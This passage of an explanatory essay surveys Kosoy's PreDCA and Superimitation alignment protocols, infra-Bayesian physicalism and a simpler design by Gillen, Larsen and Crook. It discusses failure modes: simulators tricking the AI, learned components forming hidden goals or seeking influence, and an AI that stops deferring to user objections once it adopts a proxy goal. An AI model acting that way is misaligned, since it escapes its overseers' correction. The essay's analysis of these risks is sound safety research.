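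This requires a test for whether a universe runs a given program. The summary *PreDCA* explains the test as a counterfactual, asking whether the universe would look different if the program's output had been different. For example, if a computer somewhere runs a program that checks whether 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 is prime and prints the answer, a different output would change the printout. If a different output would change nothing anywhere, the universe isn't running the program.

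Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical version the bridge transform, and it allows for intermediate cases. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. On some hypothesis, a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0, and nothing else depends on the program. The two distributions differ by 0.6. A result in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* then caps the probability that the universe is not running the program at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. There is no corresponding lower limit. Even if the lamp did not depend on the program, the universe might still be running it, because a more detailed look at the physics could reveal something that does.

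The test only makes sense if the AI can treat a program's output as uncertain, even when the program adds 2 and 2. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the bridge transform fails and implies, more or less, that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this because their beliefs are sets of probability distributions. They don't regard any distribution in the set as more likely than another, and they judge a policy by its expected result under the worst distribution.

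### The physicalist score

Kosoy and Appel define the intelligence of a program G as

$$g(G \mid \xi;\zeta,L) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \pi, \zeta) \le L_{\text{pol}}(\ulcorner G \urcorner, G^*, \zeta)\,\big].$$

Here ⌜G⌝ is the program's source code, G\* is the policy the code actually follows, and L is a loss function, which an agent tries to minimize. The prior ζ now covers hypotheses about the whole universe. $L_{\text{pol}}$ is the expected loss if the universe ran the same program in the same places, but the program's outputs followed the policy π. The score is the same as the random-policy score, except that the random policies replace the outputs of a program inside the universe.

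The formula includes the source code partly because it shows where in the universe the policy acts, and partly because a goal may refer to it. If Alice wants to be happy and an AI adopts her goal, the AI should make Alice happy, not itself. The loss function depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output, not on anyone's observations, so a goal can be transferred from one agent to another. A utility function defined on what Alice sees doesn't apply to a machine with different sensors, but all physicalist agents have loss functions defined on the same things, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out.

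Contrived goals fit this framework as easily as any other. "G outputs exactly these actions" is a fact about what a program outputs, so a loss function can reward it, and the 2021 score has no penalty for complexity. The formula in *PreDCA* adds one:

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\ulcorner G \urcorner, \pi) \ge U(\ulcorner G \urcorner, G^*)\,\big]}.$$

Dividing by this probability is the same as multiplying by 2^g, so this is the weighting that Gillen, Larsen and Crook use. (The accompanying text describes the denominator as the chance that a random policy does worse, which must be a slip. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, the formula multiplies the goal's weight by 1,024. Dividing by the chance of doing worse would multiply it by 1.001.)

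The AI still has to decide which program the user is. Infinitely many programs would have produced everything the user has done so far, and in the 2022 version of the protocol the AI chooses the one with the highest net score. This rule can credit the user with performing better in unobserved situations than in observed ones. Suppose an observer has watched the careless agent in 20 of 40 rooms, where it found the food 17 times. A program that continues at this rate finds 34 meals in all and nets 9.9 bits on "find food". A program that makes the same three mistakes and then no more finds 37 and nets 18.6, so the AI would conclude that the agent makes mistakes only in the rooms where it is observed. In 2023 Kosoy suggested choosing between equivalent programs by description length instead, but didn't work out the details.

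### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

Kosoy first called the protocol PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. An agent is a precursor of the AI if it could have followed a policy that prevented the AI's code from ever running. The programmer who starts the AI is a precursor, because she could have chosen not to. An agent whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor. This stops the AI from creating a new "user" who is easier to please.

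The AI then classifies the precursors as benign, malign or irrelevant. The malign category matters because some hypotheses place the AI in a simulation whose operators are trying to trick it into serving them. Those operators also count as precursors, and the AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Among the remaining hypotheses, it looks for a human who is causally close to it. A person typing at the AI's keyboard is closer than a colleague in the next room, and the AI can measure this by how much information its outputs share with what each of them observes.

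In the last step, the AI adopts the utility function that the user had before the AI started, so it would gain nothing by changing the user's mind afterward.

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator is an agent that receives another agent's policy and pursues the same goals much better. Kosoy now relied on ADAM to detect agents, so the AI would infer the user's beliefs along with the goal. It would then maximize the user's utility function as judged by the user's beliefs. A rational person deciding which AI to run would choose this, since they can only decide using their own beliefs. The AI can still do better than the person because it starts from those beliefs and collects more evidence.

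The argument that simulators can't mislead the AI also changed. Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. To fool an AI that closely watches its user, simulators have to simulate the user too, so the user should find the simulation about as plausible as the AI does. The conjecture is informal and unproven, and Kosoy isn't sure whether the simulators could fool the AI with only a crude copy of the user.

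She has since renamed the protocol again, to Computational Superimitation, and infra-Bayesian physicalism has become Formal Computational Realism.

### A simpler design

Gillen, Larsen and Crook wanted to keep the core of Kosoy's proposal without most of the mathematics. They assumed that the first human-level AI would resemble EfficientZero, a system that learns a model of its environment and searches for good actions within it. The AI would have separate parts:

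- a world model, trained only to predict observations;
- an "Agentometer" and a program that recognizes the operator, which together estimate what policy the operator follows;
- a "Utiliscope", which turns that estimate into probabilities for the operator's possible utility functions;
- an action selector, which searches for plans that score well on them.

The Agentometer is the hardest part. A neural network has no explicit list of the programs it is simulating, and Gillen, Larsen and Crook say it's unclear even in principle how to find them all. Computing g also requires replacing the operator's policy with random ones inside the model and seeing what happens. The bridge transform solves this in theory for a hypothesis written out explicitly, but it isn't a procedure for interpreting a trained network.

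They list other weaknesses too. The network may use concepts quite unlike human ones, and if so, a preference for short descriptions will favor goals that people would find bizarre. The world model has to represent agents in order to predict them, and some of those agents might try to gain influence. Learned shortcuts in the search could develop goals of their own. A system made of separately trained parts may also be less capable than one trained as a whole.

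Writing up the approach seems to have made them less optimistic about it. Gillen had considered hidden goals inside the AI's own components a side issue, but came to see them as the approach's main problem. Larsen concluded that systems like EfficientZero were unlikely to lead to human-level AI.

### Picking out the wrong agent

Gillen, Larsen and Crook concede that their classifier would have to be very robust to keep the AI from choosing a chess program or evolution instead of its operator. They note that Kosoy's precursor test would do part of the classifier's job.

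The test excludes most chess programs, because the AI would exist whatever moves they played. But it doesn't exclude evolution, since a different course of evolution would have produced no programmers. Causal distance could rule out evolution, but not a script that launches the AI every morning, which is also a precursor and is closer to the AI than the user is.

Only the measure of agency can rule out the script. If the script scores about as well as the thermostat did, then under the universal baseline the cutoff would have to fall in the narrow gap between the thermostat's zero and the careless human's 1.6. Under the uniform baseline the thermostat scored higher than the human, so any cutoff that excluded the script would exclude the human too. Kosoy warns that the cutoff has to be right and that the room must not contain any other agents, or the result could be the AI version of *The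 Fly*, a film in which a scientist tests a teleporter on himself and merges with an insect.

She also worries that the definition of a precursor has flaws, and she found one. Suppose that on the AI's hypothesis the programmer definitely starts the AI. "The programmer doesn't start it" then contradicts the hypothesis, so the test has no consistent case to examine and may fail to count the programmer as a precursor. She suggests also looking at vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's decision open. She had no concrete plan for the classifier when she proposed it, and she expected it to need help from outside computer science, such as a rough model of humans based on neuroscience.

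### Inferring a goal and improving on it

Even if the AI finds the right person, it faces a dilemma. Kosoy expects that an observer can infer an agent's utility function more or less perfectly only when the agent's score is extremely high. But such an agent is already doing as well as possible, so the AI can't improve on it. The AI could do better than a less successful agent, but mistakes about the agent's goal may cancel out the gain.

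In the 20-room example, "find food" is by far the most probable goal for the agent that finds the food every time, and an AI that adopts this goal will make the same 20 choices. The careless agent misses three meals, so an AI could do better, but those three rooms are also the only evidence that the agent might want something else. An AI can improve on the agent only by acting differently from it, and wherever it does, it overrides a choice that might have been deliberate.

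If the agent's three mistakes are scattered, the AI can risk getting the food that the agent left. Among the goals considered earlier, "find food" has a probability of about 88 percent, and the goals that reward leaving those three meals have about 4 percent in total. If all three mistakes are at blue doors, "find food, except behind blue doors" has a probability of about 95 percent, so the AI leaves the food where it is and does no better than the agent did.

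When she proposed PreDCA, Kosoy suspected that the ambiguity in an imperfect agent's goal could probably be resolved arbitrarily, or by a method that avoids risks. An arbitrary choice would work poorly for the agent that avoids blue doors. If the AI assumes the agent avoids them on principle when it is only confused, the agent misses three meals, and if the AI makes the opposite mistake, it acts against the agent's wishes. A cautious method would leave the meals alone, which is safe but means that a confused agent still misses them.

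In her 2023 account, Kosoy tries to solve this problem by giving the AI an advantage over the user. The AI might have more actions available, or better sensors. She finds these somewhat disappointing as a complete answer, because an AI should also be able to think better than its user. She prefers to give it a faster computer, or one that can run programs the user can't. The user could then be nearly perfect given what their own brain can compute, which would make their goal clear, and the AI could still help them.

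The absent-minded driver, who does best by taking each exit with probability ⅓, is a small case in which this can work. Suppose an observer knows about the driver's bad memory and assumes that the driver is otherwise rational. If the first exit is worth 0, a probability of exactly ⅓ is optimal only if the second exit is worth four times as much as driving past both, or if the driver doesn't care about the outcome at all. The observer can therefore infer the goal almost completely from the driver's behavior. If driving past both exits is worth 1, an assistant with a memory would raise the expected payoff from 4/3 to 4 by skipping the first exit and taking the second.

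But the observer had to know exactly what the driver's limits were. A person's limits on memory and computation are much harder to specify, and an error in specifying them leads back to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a wrong planner produces a wrong goal. Kosoy answers partly that a physicalist observer has more evidence than outward behavior. She suspects that a suitable version of ADAM would treat some of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs, as though the person were consulting a computer. The policy would then cover some of their thinking as well as their actions.

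### Goals the theory could not express

Another problem, which lasted several years, was that the 2021 form of the theory could only represent goals for which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this constraint the monotonicity principle. It makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, or death if the agent is selfish. Many people think that some lives and some worlds would be worse than nothing, but no loss function that obeys the principle can represent this, so an AI that inferred goals in this framework would have had to ascribe some other goal to them. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

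*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction. The old bridge transform always allowed for the possibility that the universe runs every program, while the new "conservative" one can imply that some programs aren't running. However, it can make an agent overconfident. If the agent knows nothing about how programs relate to the physical world, the conservative transform implies that they have no connection at all. Learning more can then add a possibility that the agent had ruled out, when it should only narrow the possibilities down.

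The same article identifies the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved a regret bound for physicalist agents, meaning a limit on how much they lose while learning about the world. Kosoy's argument that the protocol is safe depends on such results, because she wants a proof that the AI will converge to the right hypothesis. She also hasn't settled whether the AI should model its user as a physicalist or as an agent with the ordinary, self-centered view of the world.

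A mistake in inferring the goal could be hard to undo. One weakness of the protocol that Kosoy lists is that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If that function is a proxy such as "get money", the AI has no further reason to listen when the user objects. She hopes better tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger.

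No working version of any of this exists yet, and the two papers that Kosoy announced in 2025 don't attempt one. In her group's undated funding request, Kosoy describes Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate for a protocol that the group's theory might eventually support. The group, which consisted of Kosoy and Appel, had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. They asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised nothing.
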